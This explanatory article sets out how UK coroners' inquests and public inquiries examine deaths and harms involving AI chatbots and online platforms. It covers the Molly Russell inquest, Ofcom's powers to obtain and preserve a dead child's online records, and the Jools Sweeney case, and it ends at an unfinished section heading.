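# Coroners' Inquests and Public Inquiries into Harms Involving AI

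## What inquests and public inquiries can decide

A coroner's inquest is a public hearing that establishes who died, and when, where and how. A public inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up into an event or failure of wide concern; some countries call it a royal commission or a commission of inquiry. Both aim to find facts and, where possible, prevent a recurrence. Neither can convict anyone or award damages. Coroners have recently begun to find conversations with AI chatbots among their evidence, so it matters which questions about those conversations they may answer.

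### The coroner's inquest

In England and Wales, a coroner is an independent judicial officer, almost always a barrister or solicitor, whom a local authority appoints but does not control. (Scotland has no coroners, and Northern Ireland has its own coroners' law.) Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a senior coroner must investigate when a body lies in the coroner's area and there is reason to suspect that the death was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody or some other form of state detention. This duty does not depend on an allegation of wrongdoing, or on whether a company whose product may have been involved has an office in the country.

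Most deaths do not lead to an inquest. Charlotte Godber, a barrister for the Lampard Inquiry (2025), which is examining the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, gave that inquiry the figures for 2023. Of 581,367 registered deaths, 34 per cent went to a coroner, and fewer than a fifth of those needed an inquest, which made 36,855 inquests, or about one for every sixteen deaths. The average inquest took 31.5 weeks, but Godber warned against trusting the average because some families were still waiting after five, seven or eight years.

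An inquest has no prosecution or defence, and no one faces a charge. The coroner sets the scope, chooses the witnesses and questions them first. Interested persons, who have a legal right to take part, may then ask questions, usually through lawyers. They include close relatives and anyone whose act or omission may have caused or contributed to the death, which can include the provider of an online platform or an AI service. Such a company can afford lawyers, but most bereaved families have none because legal aid for inquests is rare. The coroner can also demand documents and testimony under Schedule 5 to the 2009 Act, and anyone who ignores the demand can be fined up to £1,000. Parliament has since added special powers over some online records.

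The coroner usually decides alone, but must call a jury of seven to eleven people for violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths in custody, for deaths that result from what a police officer did on duty, and for deaths from accidents, poisonings and diseases that the law requires to be reported to the authorities. In other cases the coroner may call a jury if there is good reason to.

At the end of an inquest, the coroner or jury must decide who the person was, and how, when and where they came by their death. They may not express an opinion on anything else. The argument is nearly always about "how", which could mean anything from the medical cause to a chain of events going back years. In an ordinary inquest it means "by what means". When the state may have breached its duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it has the wider meaning "by what means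 and in what circumstances". A commercial chatbot is not part of the state, so a conversation with one does not by itself bring in the wider meaning, but the unnatural death of a detained psychiatric patient does, whether or not the patient had been using a chatbot.

Coroners in ordinary inquests may still look into the wider circumstances if these could have caused the death, but they have great freedom not to. Zoe Morrow died in 2021 while under the care of a mental health trust. The trust's own reviews found gaps and missed opportunities in her care, though the trust concluded that none of them had contributed to her death. The coroner treated the care as background and asked only about the immediate circumstances. When Morrow's brother applied to the High Court for a fresh inquest, Lady Justice Whipple (2025), in *Shaun Morrow v HM Assistant Coroner for Merseyside*, held that the coroner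 was entitled to limit the inquest in this way, and thought that most coroners would have done much the same. On that reasoning, a coroner could probably leave a dead person's stored conversations with a chatbot out of an inquest altogether. The family would have no ordinary appeal, but they could seek judicial review or ask the Attorney General for permission to apply to the High Court. The Morrows took the second route, and their hearing came three years after the inquest.

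Coroners keep the question narrow partly because they may not decide liability. Under section 10(2) of the 2009 Act, the answers to the four questions may not be "framed in such a way as to appear to determine" any civil liability, such as whether a company owes damages for negligence, or criminal liability "on the part of a named person". The criminal restriction applies only when a person is named, so a coroner can still record that someone was unlawfully killed.

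Coroners can also state facts that most readers will take as criticism. In July 2026 the senior coroner Graeme Irvine concluded that Corey Junior Davis, a 14-year-old shot in London in 2017, was unlawfully killed. According to *Inquest into death of 14-year-old boy shot dead in London gang violence* (2026), by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, Irvine also found that admitted failings by the Metropolitan Police, Newham council and a housing trust possibly contributed to the death. That finding did not make any of the three liable, and it was weaker than the normal finding that a failing probably contributed.

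Many inquests end with a short conclusion from a standard list: natural causes, accident, suicide, unlawful killing, road traffic collision and a few others. None of these can identify a product or a company. A finding about an AI system would have to go into a narrative conclusion, a brief written account of how the death came about. In an ordinary inquest, this account must be neutral and factual. A coroner or jury may use words like "inadequate" or "failure" only where Article 2 applies.

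### The public inquiry

Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, only a minister in the UK government or a devolved government can set up a public inquiry; coroners and families cannot require one. The minister may do so when events have caused or could cause public concern, or when people fear that something may have happened. The events need not involve a death. A minister's refusal can be challenged in court. *Public Inquiries*, by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, describes winning on the substance as difficult but not unheard of, and adds that the threat of a case is sometimes enough. Ministers have set up only a few dozen inquiries under the Act, while there are tens of thousands of inquests every year.

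The minister appoints the chair, who sits alone or with other panel members. The chair is often a serving or retired judge but need not be. The minister also writes the terms of reference, after consulting the chair, and the panel has no powers outside them. If the terms cover only how the police behaved before an attack, the chair cannot investigate how an AI company trained its chatbot. The minister can later amend the terms, suspend the inquiry during a prosecution, or end it early, but must give Parliament written reasons for suspending or ending it. Either the minister or the chair can appoint assessors, who are specialists that advise the panel, and nothing in the Act would stop them from choosing machine-learning engineers.

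Under the *Inquiries Act 2005, Section 21*, the chair of an inquiry can by written notice require a person to testify, write a statement, hand over documents, or produce "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. That last phrase looks broad enough to cover software, but how far it would extend to a working copy of an AI model is an open question. The notice covers only what a person possesses or has a right to possess. A recipient can object that complying would be unreasonable, and the chair must then weigh how important the information is to the public. Legal privilege protects documents in an inquiry to the same extent as in a civil court.

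Ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and in England and Wales only the chair can prosecute it. The maximum sentence there was 51 weeks in prison when Parliament passed the Act. Deliberately hiding or destroying a relevant document during an inquiry is a separate offence. The chair can also ask the High Court to enforce a notice, which is probably a more effective threat against a large company. A company can ask the chair to keep commercially sensitive material private.

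Some inquiries start without any of these powers because a minister sets them up informally, outside the Act. They rely on witnesses to cooperate voluntarily, and the minister can convert them into statutory inquiries if that cooperation fails. The Lampard Inquiry began this way, as did the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. A public inquiry can also replace an inquest, for instance when the evidence is too secret for a coroner to consider.

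Like a coroner, an inquiry panel has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability. But under section 2 of the 2005 Act, the panel need not avoid a finding because someone might infer liability from it. Section 10 of the coroners' Act gives coroners no such protection. A panel can therefore write that a company knew of a danger and did nothing about it, and leave the question of liability to the courts. The report goes to the minister and must then be published in full, except for passages that must be withheld by law or in the public interest.

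Compelled evidence has not always been honest. On 14 July 2026, MPs voted for the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster and the police cover-up that followed (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The bill would create a duty of candour in inquests and inquiries. It had not become law when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) at the end of October. The duty would apply to public authorities and officials, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026), so it would affect a police force that used an AI tool more than the private company that sold it.

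### How other countries differ

In British Columbia, most investigations of a death end with a coroner's written report and no hearing. At every inquest, a coroner presides and a jury hears the evidence. The jury classifies the death as natural, accidental, suicide, homicide or undetermined, and "homicide" here does not imply a crime. Jurors may not find anyone legally responsible, but they may make recommendations, which in England and Wales is the coroner's job.

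Like British public inquiries, royal commissions in Australia, New Zealand and Canada are appointed by a government, which sets their terms, and can summon witnesses and documents. Some come closer to assigning blame. In 2023, the Australian commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, referred individuals to other authorities for possible prosecution or civil action.

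In the United States, a suspicious death goes to a coroner or a medical examiner, depending on the state or county. A coroner is often elected and may have no medical training, while a medical examiner is an appointed doctor. Either official certifies the cause and manner of death, normally without a public hearing. A few places still hold inquests, but they are rare. A family that wants to know what a chatbot told a relative will more likely sue and rely on discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over documents.

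### Four meanings of accountability

People who call for accountability after a death may want an explanation of what happened, a finding of blame, compensation, or a change that prevents a repeat, and they often want all four. Inquests and public inquiries are good at explaining what happened and can do something to prevent a repeat, but they can do little directly about blame or compensation.

An inquest can explain a death without deciding that anyone broke the law. Leo Barber died in November 2023, aged 16, after reading a website that dealt with suicide. The coroner, Edmund Gritt, concluded that the site had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to his death (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report*, 2025). Gritt did not rule on whether the people who ran the site were liable to anyone. The police could trace what Leo had done online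 only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without those, Gritt wrote, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". A public inquiry can explain more, because its terms of reference can cover years of decisions inside a company or a ministry, while an inquest must focus on one person's death.

Only the criminal and civil courts can decide legal liability. An inquiry can publicly criticise people by name after they have had to answer questions. An ordinary inquest can do less, because the coroner's conclusion must be neutral.

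Compensation comes from a settlement or a civil court. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal group, filed three lawsuits in San Francisco in October 2026 against OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. In another suit, which CBS News covered in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. An inquest can bring out evidence that helps a family's civil case, but a coroner cannot order a payment. An inquiry panel may recommend a compensation scheme, but ministers or the company decide whether to fund it.

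Inquests and public inquiries both have a role in prevention. The law firm Hill Dickinson lists prevention among the basic questions for any public inquiry, along with what happened. A coroner who learns of a continuing risk to life must write to whoever could reduce it, and the recipient must reply, normally within 56 days. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt wrote to the managing director of Google UK & Ireland. The letter creates only a duty to reply, and neither a coroner nor an inquiry chair can order a company to change its product.

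### Three kinds of AI-involved harm

An AI-involved harm is a death, injury or serious wrong in which an AI system may have played a part. The definition includes possible involvement because an investigation usually has to find out whether the system did play a part. Most cases that coroners and ministers are likely to see fall into three kinds.

In the first, someone talks to a chatbot and then dies. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died in May 2025. On 31 March 2026 an inquest in Winchester heard that he had asked ChatGPT about suicide in the hours before his death, according to the news summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT*. In England and Wales a death like this automatically leads to an inquest, because the coroner has reason to suspect that it was unnatural. The inquest does not automatically examine the conversation. Someone has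 to know that a chat log exists and obtain it, and the coroner has to accept that it is relevant to how the person died. If the person survives with lasting injuries, there is no inquest, and unless a minister sets up an inquiry they are left with the courts and the regulators.

In the second kind of case, an attacker has used a chatbot beforehand. In March 2026 the chief coroner of British Columbia ordered an inquest into the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in which nine people died, and said it would look at the part AI had played. The provider had reportedly banned one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts without telling the police (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). In England a coroner would have to investigate every death in such an attack, because each would be violent. But prosecutors can require the coroner to suspend the investigation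 while they bring charges, and after a murder conviction the coroner may never resume it, even though the trial may hardly have covered the provider's conduct. If the attacker is dead, there is no trial to wait for, so the provider is more likely to face a coroner's questions than if the attacker has gone to prison. A public inquiry could examine the provider's conduct in either case, and could also cover the people who were injured.

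The third kind is the automated system that injures or wrongs people directly. There will be an inquest if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, but not if it leaves the pedestrian paralysed. Nor will there be one when software wrongly stops people's benefits or marks them as fraudsters, even if it does this to thousands. The nearest British precedent is Horizon, although it was ordinary accounting software and involved no AI. It showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted people who ran the branches. If someone wronged in this way later takes their own life, a coroner must hold an inquest, but only into that death. Only a public inquiry could examine the system itself and what it did to everybody else, and a minister would have to choose to hold one.

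## The Molly Russell inquest

A coroner investigating a single death can examine how a computer system affected the person who died. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, did this in the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow who died in November 2017. In September 2022 he concluded that material she had seen online had probably contributed to her death, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking for it. Much of the time between her death and his conclusion was spent finding out what she had seen.

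### Obtaining the posts

Walker opened an investigation on 21 November 2017, the day Molly died, and an inquest ten days later. According to the BBC's November 2019 news report *Molly Russell*, Molly's father, Ian Russell, found graphic posts about suicide and self-harm on her Instagram and Pinterest accounts. On Pinterest, people collect images, called Pins, on themed boards. Instagram belongs to Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.

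The Legal Aid Agency at first refused to pay for the family's lawyers because it did not think the inquest had "wide public interest". It reversed that decision in March 2019 after an appeal, according to 1COR (2019), the chambers of the family's barristers.

Adams, in *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data*, reported that neither Molly's family nor Apple could unlock her iPhone and iPod Touch. The Metropolitan Police unlocked them and retrieved the equivalent of 50,000 pages, but could not open some encrypted apps. The police first told the family that they could hand over the material, then said that a legal problem prevented it.

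Walker therefore served a notice on Pinterest, and in November 2019 he announced that he would demand records from Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp, all of which Molly had used on the night she died. The BBC thought it was the first time a coroner had done this. Walker wanted to know whether the "accumulated effect" of the material had "overwhelmed" her, so the lawyers needed the full series of posts, with dates, rather than a few of the worst examples.

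In 2020, Pinterest supplied records of Molly's activity on its platform. Merry Varney, the family's solicitor at Leigh Day, wrote in *A family's battle against the tech giants* (2022) that Pinterest sent everything at once, and that for each Pin the lawyers could see when Molly had looked at it and what she had done with it, even if she had only paused on it.

Facebook's first batch of data reached the family the night before a hearing in late September 2020. It covered Instagram posts that Molly had liked, saved or shared, but not posts she had only looked at. By the next hearing, in February 2021, the lawyers had found that they could use little of it. LBC's *'Concern' over some social media material Molly Russell accessed before she died* (2021) reported that Facebook had sent "enormous" spreadsheets of links instead of the posts themselves. Some links were dead because the post had gone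 or the account was private, and Facebook had redacted some account names. Oliver Sanders, the family's barrister, told Walker that Facebook would talk about the broken links but was "not willing to discuss what other data they might have". Instagram's head of public policy, Tara Hopkins, replied that the company had to respect the privacy of other users and had offered to answer follow-up questions. "Every day the inquest is delayed presents a potential risk to others," Walker said.

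A year later, on 18 February 2022, Walker made a more specific order, requiring Meta to disclose what its algorithms had shown Molly or how they had chosen what to promote to her. He also asked for the company's research and for posts from private accounts that she had saved or liked. Meta had argued that data protection law prevented disclosure. In mid-March it handed over about 36,000 pages of redacted material (Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022)). The full hearing was twelve working days away, and Walker had to postpone it. Ian Russell called the timing "shameful". Meta's barrister, Caoilfhionn Gallagher, told the court that it was "quite wrong to suggest Meta failed to provide the data" (Mathers (2022), *Molly Russell's father slams Facebook's 'shameful' evidence 'dump' after inquest delay*). She said the company had first had to consider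 other users, including children with whom Molly might have been in contact.

On the evening of 23 August 2022, less than a month before the new hearing date, Meta sent more than 1,200 further posts. According to Varney, they included some of the most horrific videos the court would see. The family never received a list of everything Instagram had shown Molly.

In the last six months of her life, Molly liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (The Independent's *Molly Russell*). That is about one post in eight, or eleven or twelve a day. She must have seen more, since the count leaves out posts she read and scrolled past. Over the same period she had more than 15,000 interactions on Pinterest, including 3,000 saves. One of her boards there held 469 Pins of mostly bleak material, and a more hopeful one, named Stay Strong, held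 155. Twitter gave her father access to her account, where she had posted or reposted 460 times and appealed to celebrities for help.

The inquest took nearly five years, far longer than most, and Meta was responsible for only part of the delay. The dispute over legal aid and the trouble with the devices took up much of the first two years. Finding a psychiatrist able to judge the material and reading through it also took time. Varney did much of the reading herself, some of it at home during the pandemic, and sought professional help to cope with its effect on her.

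Meta's argument about privacy had some substance. The record of what Molly liked included other people's posts, some of them by children with private accounts. Pinterest may have had an easier job, because a Pin is often just a picture found on the internet. Redaction eventually solved the problem, and the family's lawyers said it could have done so all along. Privacy also does not explain why Facebook refused even to discuss what other data it held. The fine for ignoring a coroner's demand is too small to worry a company of Meta's size. The campaign group Clean Up the Internet notes that companies had avoided disclosure in some earlier inquests, and that Walker might not have been able to reach his conclusion if they had done so again.

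### What the witnesses said

Both companies wanted their American executives to give evidence by video link. Walker ordered them to come to London, as 1COR (2022) reported two weeks before the hearing. The first day, 20 September, was spent on legal argument over which documents the press could see. Ian Russell gave evidence on the second day. He described what he had found on his daughter's accounts as "the ghetto of the online world" and said he believed social media had helped to kill her.

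Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Sanders took him through emails Pinterest had sent her, one headed "10 depression pins you might like". Hoffman said he deeply regretted what she had seen and would not show it to his own children. He also said that content breaking Pinterest's rules "still likely exists on our platform" (LBC, *Boss admits Pinterest 'not safe' when Molly Russell used site*), and called the site "safe but imperfect".

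Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, gave evidence over two days, mostly defending Instagram. When Walker asked her whether the posts that the family said encouraged suicide or self-harm were safe, she said, "yes, it is safe". She accepted that two posts shown to the court had broken Instagram's rules and apologised for them (Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022)). When asked whether it was obviously unsafe for children to see graphic suicide imagery, she said, "I don't know… these are complicated issues". She also denied that Instagram had used children as "guinea pigs" in 2016, when it introduced an algorithm to order posts in users' feeds.

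Lagone defended her position by telling the court that many of the posts were a "cry for help" and that it was "safe for people to be able to express themselves". Suicide-prevention experts have similarly argued against deleting everything that a distressed person writes. This argument concerns the people who wrote the posts, whereas the inquest was about a 14-year-old who read them in large numbers. Instagram could have left a post up without recommending it to a child, a point Lagone's answer did not address.

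The court watched 17 of the video clips. The lawyers had discussed whether to edit them first, but Walker refused, saying that Molly "had no such choice", according to the day-by-day account in *Molly's Inquest*. The account is by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that her family set up in 2018. The deputy head of Molly's school, who was in charge of child protection, said she had not known the extent of what Molly could see.

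Navin Venugopal, the child psychiatrist who served as the independent expert, slept badly for weeks after reviewing the material. He told the court that it was not safe for Molly Russell, had probably put her at risk, and would "certainly affect her and made her feel more hopeless".

Venugopal's evidence was strongest on Molly's state of mind. It was harder to show that the posts had played a part in her death, since a depressed teenager may go looking for bleak posts, and the large number in her account did not establish whether the depression or the posts came first. But Pinterest's emails showed that at least some of the material had reached Molly without her looking for it. Sanders also argued that the language of the posts reappeared in her own notes "almost word for word", which suggested that the posts had "shaped her actions". He asked Walker to find that they had probably caused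 or contributed to her death.

### The coroner's conclusion

Walker gave a narrative conclusion on 30 September 2022, finding that Molly "died from an act of self-harm whilst suffering from depression and the negative ...".

Walker did not record suicide, because he did not "think it would be safe" to do so. He said Molly was at "a transition period in her young life" that made some kinds of communication difficult (O'Sullivan, 2022, *Social media and online suicide content contributed to Molly Russell's death*). She had also seen material that might have influenced her, and her depression had become more serious. To record suicide, a coroner has to find that the person probably intended to die. Walker seems to have doubted that he could say this of a child in her condition.

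In his fuller findings, Walker said that some of the online content romanticised self-harm, some discouraged Molly from talking to people who could have helped, and some presented suicide as the inevitable end of a condition from which nobody recovered. He wrote in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that it was "likely" that this material had harmed the mental health of a girl who was already ill and vulnerable because of her age, and that it "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". "Likely" and "more than minimal" are the two parts of the legal test for contribution. A cause can pass that test without being the main one, and Walker put Molly's depression first.

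The coroner was more cautious about the algorithms. He found that they had led "in some circumstances" to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Such periods, "if involving this content", were likely to have had a bad effect on her. His finding that online material contributed to her death covers what she viewed, however it reached her. Without a full record of what Instagram had recommended, he would have found it hard to reach a much stronger conclusion about the algorithms.

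Outside the court, Ian Russell said that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". This overstates the legal position, because a coroner may not decide civil liability and Walker's findings refer only to "platforms" and "sites" without naming any. But Walker did find that some of them "were not safe" because they let a 14-year-old see adult content. Pinterest had admitted this, while Meta had spent two days denying it.

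### The report and the replies

On 13 October 2022 Walker sent a prevention of future deaths report, also known as a Regulation 28 report, to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap (which runs Snapchat) and Twitter. He listed six concerns:

1. Children and adults used the same platforms, with no separate part for children.
2. The platforms did not verify a user's age at sign-up.
3. They did not control content so that it suited the user's age.
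4. They used algorithms to supply content together with adverts.
5. Parents and carers could neither see nor control what a child was viewing.
6. Parents and carers could not link a child's account to their own in order to monitor it.

He recommended that the government review all of these, along with how long platforms keep material a child has viewed. He also asked it to consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children from harmful content. He could "see no reason" why the companies would not want to consider regulating themselves in the meantime. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reported that the family's barrister had asked him to send the report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, as well, but Ofcom was not among the recipients.

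The culture secretary, Donelan (2022), replied for the government on 8 December, relying almost entirely on the Online Safety Bill, which ministers had put before Parliament that March. The bill would make Ofcom the regulator and require platforms to assess the risks to children, including those from their algorithms, but it would not require any particular method of checking ages. Ofcom's codes of practice might include linked accounts for parents "where proportionate". Donelan also mentioned recent additions to the bill, including a new offence of encouraging self-harm and a duty on the largest platforms to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The letter did not address how long platforms should keep the material a child has viewed, the only recommendation that would have directly helped coroners in later cases.

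Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), a letter of 6 December, mostly lists what Instagram already did. Instagram had no separate platform for teenagers, but it gave new users under 18 private accounts by default and set the accounts of those under 16 to limit sensitive content. It prompted teenagers who lingered on one topic to look at another. Meta cited a new age check, by video selfie or identity document, for anyone who tried to change their date of birth to make themselves an adult. If the teenager agreed, parents could supervise the account and see who their child followed and how long they used the app, but not which posts they viewed. Meta was testing some new tools but gave no dates for them, although Walker's report had asked for a timetable.

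Pinterest replied two days later with five commitments for the end of 2023. The first, which Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) tied to her case, was to look for ways to limit how much depressive content reached teenagers, for instance by no longer offering "more like this" after a teenager opened a Pin of that kind. The company had already decided to delete jokes, memes and artwork that referred to suicide or self-harm, instead of only limiting their spread. An outside company would test its moderation, and it would consult mental health experts about the help it offered to people who searched for such content. The fifth commitment was only to keep working on age checks. Pinterest also conceded that, apart from advertising, teenagers saw the same content as adults. It said only that it was "actively considering best practices" on linking parents' accounts.

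The other two companies had taken no part in the inquest. Walker wrote to them because Molly had held accounts with both. He put the same six concerns to them as to Meta and Pinterest, which made it easy for them to answer in general terms. Snap (2022) thanked him for his "initial request for information" and explained that Snapchat opened on a camera, not a feed of recommended posts. Snap had launched a tool that summer to show parents whom their teenagers were messaging, and promised to add content controls. It thought the best place to check ages was the app stores, which Apple and Google run.

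Twitter asked for more time and replied in February 2023, two months after the others. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) pointed out that the company had not been an interested person and so had not seen the evidence. Twitter was the only company to argue openly against Walker's first concern. It wrote that teenagers will always discuss their feelings online, and that adults on the same platform can look out for them, while other teenagers may not know how to respond.

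Ian Russell called the replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" and said they showed "a 'business as usual' approach", particularly from Meta (LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'*). His criticism is fair to Meta but rather harsh on Pinterest. All five recipients replied, but a reply is also meant to give a timetable for action or explain why no action will be taken, and only Pinterest set a date for what it promised.

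### What changed because of the case

Several changes that people connect with the inquest came before it. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in February 2019 and extended the ban to drawings and cartoons that October, almost three years before Walker heard the evidence. The company acted under pressure, much of it from Ian Russell, who had publicly said Instagram was partly responsible. The family's campaign therefore contributed to those rules, but the inquest did not. Most of the tools in Meta's letter also existed before Walker's report, and Meta explained them by citing research, experts and the privacy regulator's code for children's services.

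The Online Safety Act was already in progress before the inquest ended, although people sometimes credit the inquest with producing it. The government had proposed a regulator for online harms in 2019, and the bill had been in Parliament for six months when Walker gave his conclusion. Two of his main recommendations, a regulator and a law, were for things ministers were already doing. The case probably helped the bill through. Campaigners and the Labour opposition both cited it at once in calling for faster progress. In 2023 Varney showed members of the House of Lords some of what Molly had seen, at an event organised by Baroness Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on children's safety online (Leigh Day). The bill became law that October. It is unclear how much longer it would have taken, or how much weaker it would have been, without the case.

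Pinterest's commitments are more clearly linked to the report, since the company made them in response to it and named Molly as a reason. However, a coroner has no power to check whether a company has kept such commitments. Campaigners were not satisfied with the industry as a whole. When a documentary about the case, *Molly vs The Machines*, came out in 2026, Amnesty International's *UK* (2026) called it further evidence that social media needed a complete redesign.

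The inquest's clearest result concerned access to evidence. A few hours after Walker's conclusion on 30 September 2022, Kidron announced an amendment to the Online Safety Bill to help bereaved parents obtain information from social media companies (ITV News' *How Molly Russell's family held Big Tech accountable*). Parliament later allowed coroners to obtain a dead child's online records through Ofcom.

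## Getting a dead person's online records in the United Kingdom

The coroner Andrew Walker had to seek Molly Russell's records with a notice that carried a maximum fine of £1,000. Coroners can still use that notice. Since 2024 they have also been able to ask Ofcom to obtain a dead child's records, and since 2025 to ask it to stop a company from deleting them. These newer powers do not apply when an adult dies. Parliament passed them with social media in mind, and they apply unevenly to AI chatbots.

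### The coroner's own notice

In the Chief Coroner's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding social media use*, dated September 2025, Judge Alexia Durran advises coroners to ask for records informally first unless the circumstances are exceptional. If that fails, the coroner can serve a notice under Schedule 5 to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, requiring the company to produce documents or a written statement. Neither the dead person's age nor the type of service matters, so a coroner could use a notice to ask OpenAI for an adult's ChatGPT log.

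The small fine is one weakness of this power. The notice may also have little force against a company in another country. A coroner can obtain only what the company still holds, which may be very little by the time anyone asks.

### How section 101 works

Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 1 April 2024, lets Ofcom demand information from a provider to answer a coroner who is investigating a child's death. The coroner sends a Schedule 5 notice to Ofcom, and Ofcom sends its own notice to the provider. Coroners in Northern Ireland can make the same request under their own law (Ofcom, 2024), as can procurators fiscal, the prosecutors who investigate deaths in Scotland. Parents and the police cannot use section 101.

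Ofcom can ask the company for:

- the content that the child came across on the service;
- how the child came across it, including the part that algorithms played;
- what the child did with it, such as sharing it, saving it or pausing on it;
- anything that the child wrote, uploaded or shared.

The second item covers the kind of information Walker never fully obtained from Meta, a record of the content Instagram had recommended to Molly. Ofcom can also ask about a living person's account if it is relevant to the death, for instance because that person had bullied the child.

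Ofcom can refuse a coroner's request. According to its *Online safety information gathering guidance*, it decides case by case whether a notice to the company would be proportionate. It expects the coroner to name the child and the services, describe the information needed and the period it should cover, and give any usernames or contact details the child is known to have used. The coroner's deadline must leave Ofcom enough time to write to the company and get an answer. Ofcom normally discusses all this with the coroner before the formal request.

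That discussion may spare coroners some of the trouble that the Russell family's lawyers had with Facebook's spreadsheets. Ofcom can suggest wording that produces readable records and write to several companies at once. For example, Durran says that a coroner who wants to know how a platform recommends posts may learn more from a plain description of the system than from its code.

A company also faces much heavier penalties from Ofcom than from a coroner. Failing to comply with Ofcom's notice is an offence, and Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* describes a failed challenge to Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation, in a case that did not involve a coroner. The court ruled that the three companies had not shown the requests to be disproportionately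 burdensome.

Parents who write to a platform themselves have separate, weaker rights. The Act requires some of the larger services to explain how they handle such requests and to respond to them. Ofcom's *Supporting bereaved parents to get the answers they need from online services* (2025), which introduced draft guidance on these duties, proposed a helpline or similar support, prompt replies and a simple complaints process. A company could do all of this and still decline to give parents the records.

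### Jools Sweeney and the deleted data

Jools Sweeney, a 14-year-old from Gloucestershire, died in hospital on 13 April 2022. He had made plans for the next day and had no history of mental illness, although friends recalled a few remarks about self-harm. His inquest, on 29 September 2022, took less than half an hour. The assistant coroner recorded that his family could offer no explanation. Walker gave his conclusion in Molly Russell's inquest the following day.

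The police had told the coroner that they found nothing of note on Jools's devices. It later emerged that the detective in charge had no training in digital forensics and had searched his phone by hand, seeing only what an ordinary user could see. She had asked TikTok for data, but the company declined to provide any without a court order. She could not get an order because she was not investigating an indictable offence, one serious enough to be tried in the Crown Court. No coroner had contacted TikTok.

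Jools's mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business and investigated the death herself. She found two more TikTok accounts that the police had not known about, and obtained data showing that Jools had logged in about 30 times a day. Some of the videos he had opened were no longer available. Roome thought TikTok had probably removed them as inappropriate, and suspected that he had died attempting an online challenge. Investigators she hired found a different lead. A week before his death, a stranger pretending to be a friend had sent Jools a link on Instagram, and he may have lost control of his account by opening it.

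On 16 July 2026 the High Court quashed the original inquest and ordered a new one in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026). The judges considered some of the written arguments "little more than assertion, verging on speculation", and pointed out that only some of the new lines of inquiry concerned TikTok. But their reasons for a new inquest included the fact that the police had never had any data from the social media companies.

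The new coroner will not be able to see all of Jools's TikTok data. TikTok's solicitor told the court that the company had deleted some behavioural data about his accounts, under its ordinary retention policy, before it knew he had died. The company still had his login records, lists of the videos he had liked, and any of those videos that still existed. Nobody can say whether the deleted data would have explained his death. Roome and other bereaved parents therefore pressed for a law that would stop deletion before anyone knew whether the records mattered.

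### Preservation at the coroner's request

Parliament first responded with section 124 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect on 30 September 2025. It added preservation to section 101. A coroner investigating a child's death can now ask Ofcom to send a company a Data Preservation Notice, and Ofcom must send it if the coroner has supplied the required details. The company must then keep whatever it holds about the child and take reasonable steps without delay to prevent deletion. If it can find nothing, it must tell Ofcom.

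To make the request, a coroner gives the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses, and the services that may be relevant. Phone numbers and usernames are optional but make the company more likely to find the right account. The company keeps the data for a year. The coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary, but has to keep track of the end date, because the company may delete the data after that.

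The notice does not give the coroner the data. To get it, the coroner needs the company's agreement, a Schedule 5 notice to the company, or a request through Ofcom under section 101. This separation lets a coroner have records kept early without having to justify reading them.

Records can be lost if coroners delay, because some companies delete data soon after an account becomes inactive. Durran advises coroners to ask the family about the child's internet use whenever they cannot rule out its relevance, and to act even if the family is unsure of the details. Relying on the family still leaves much of the work to parents in the first days after a death. Ofcom's *Preserving information about a child's online activity following a coroner's request* (2025) acknowledged the strain of searching a dead child's phone for account names. Parents also cannot report accounts they have never heard of,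 and Jools had two TikTok accounts that his mother discovered only later.

### Automatic preservation

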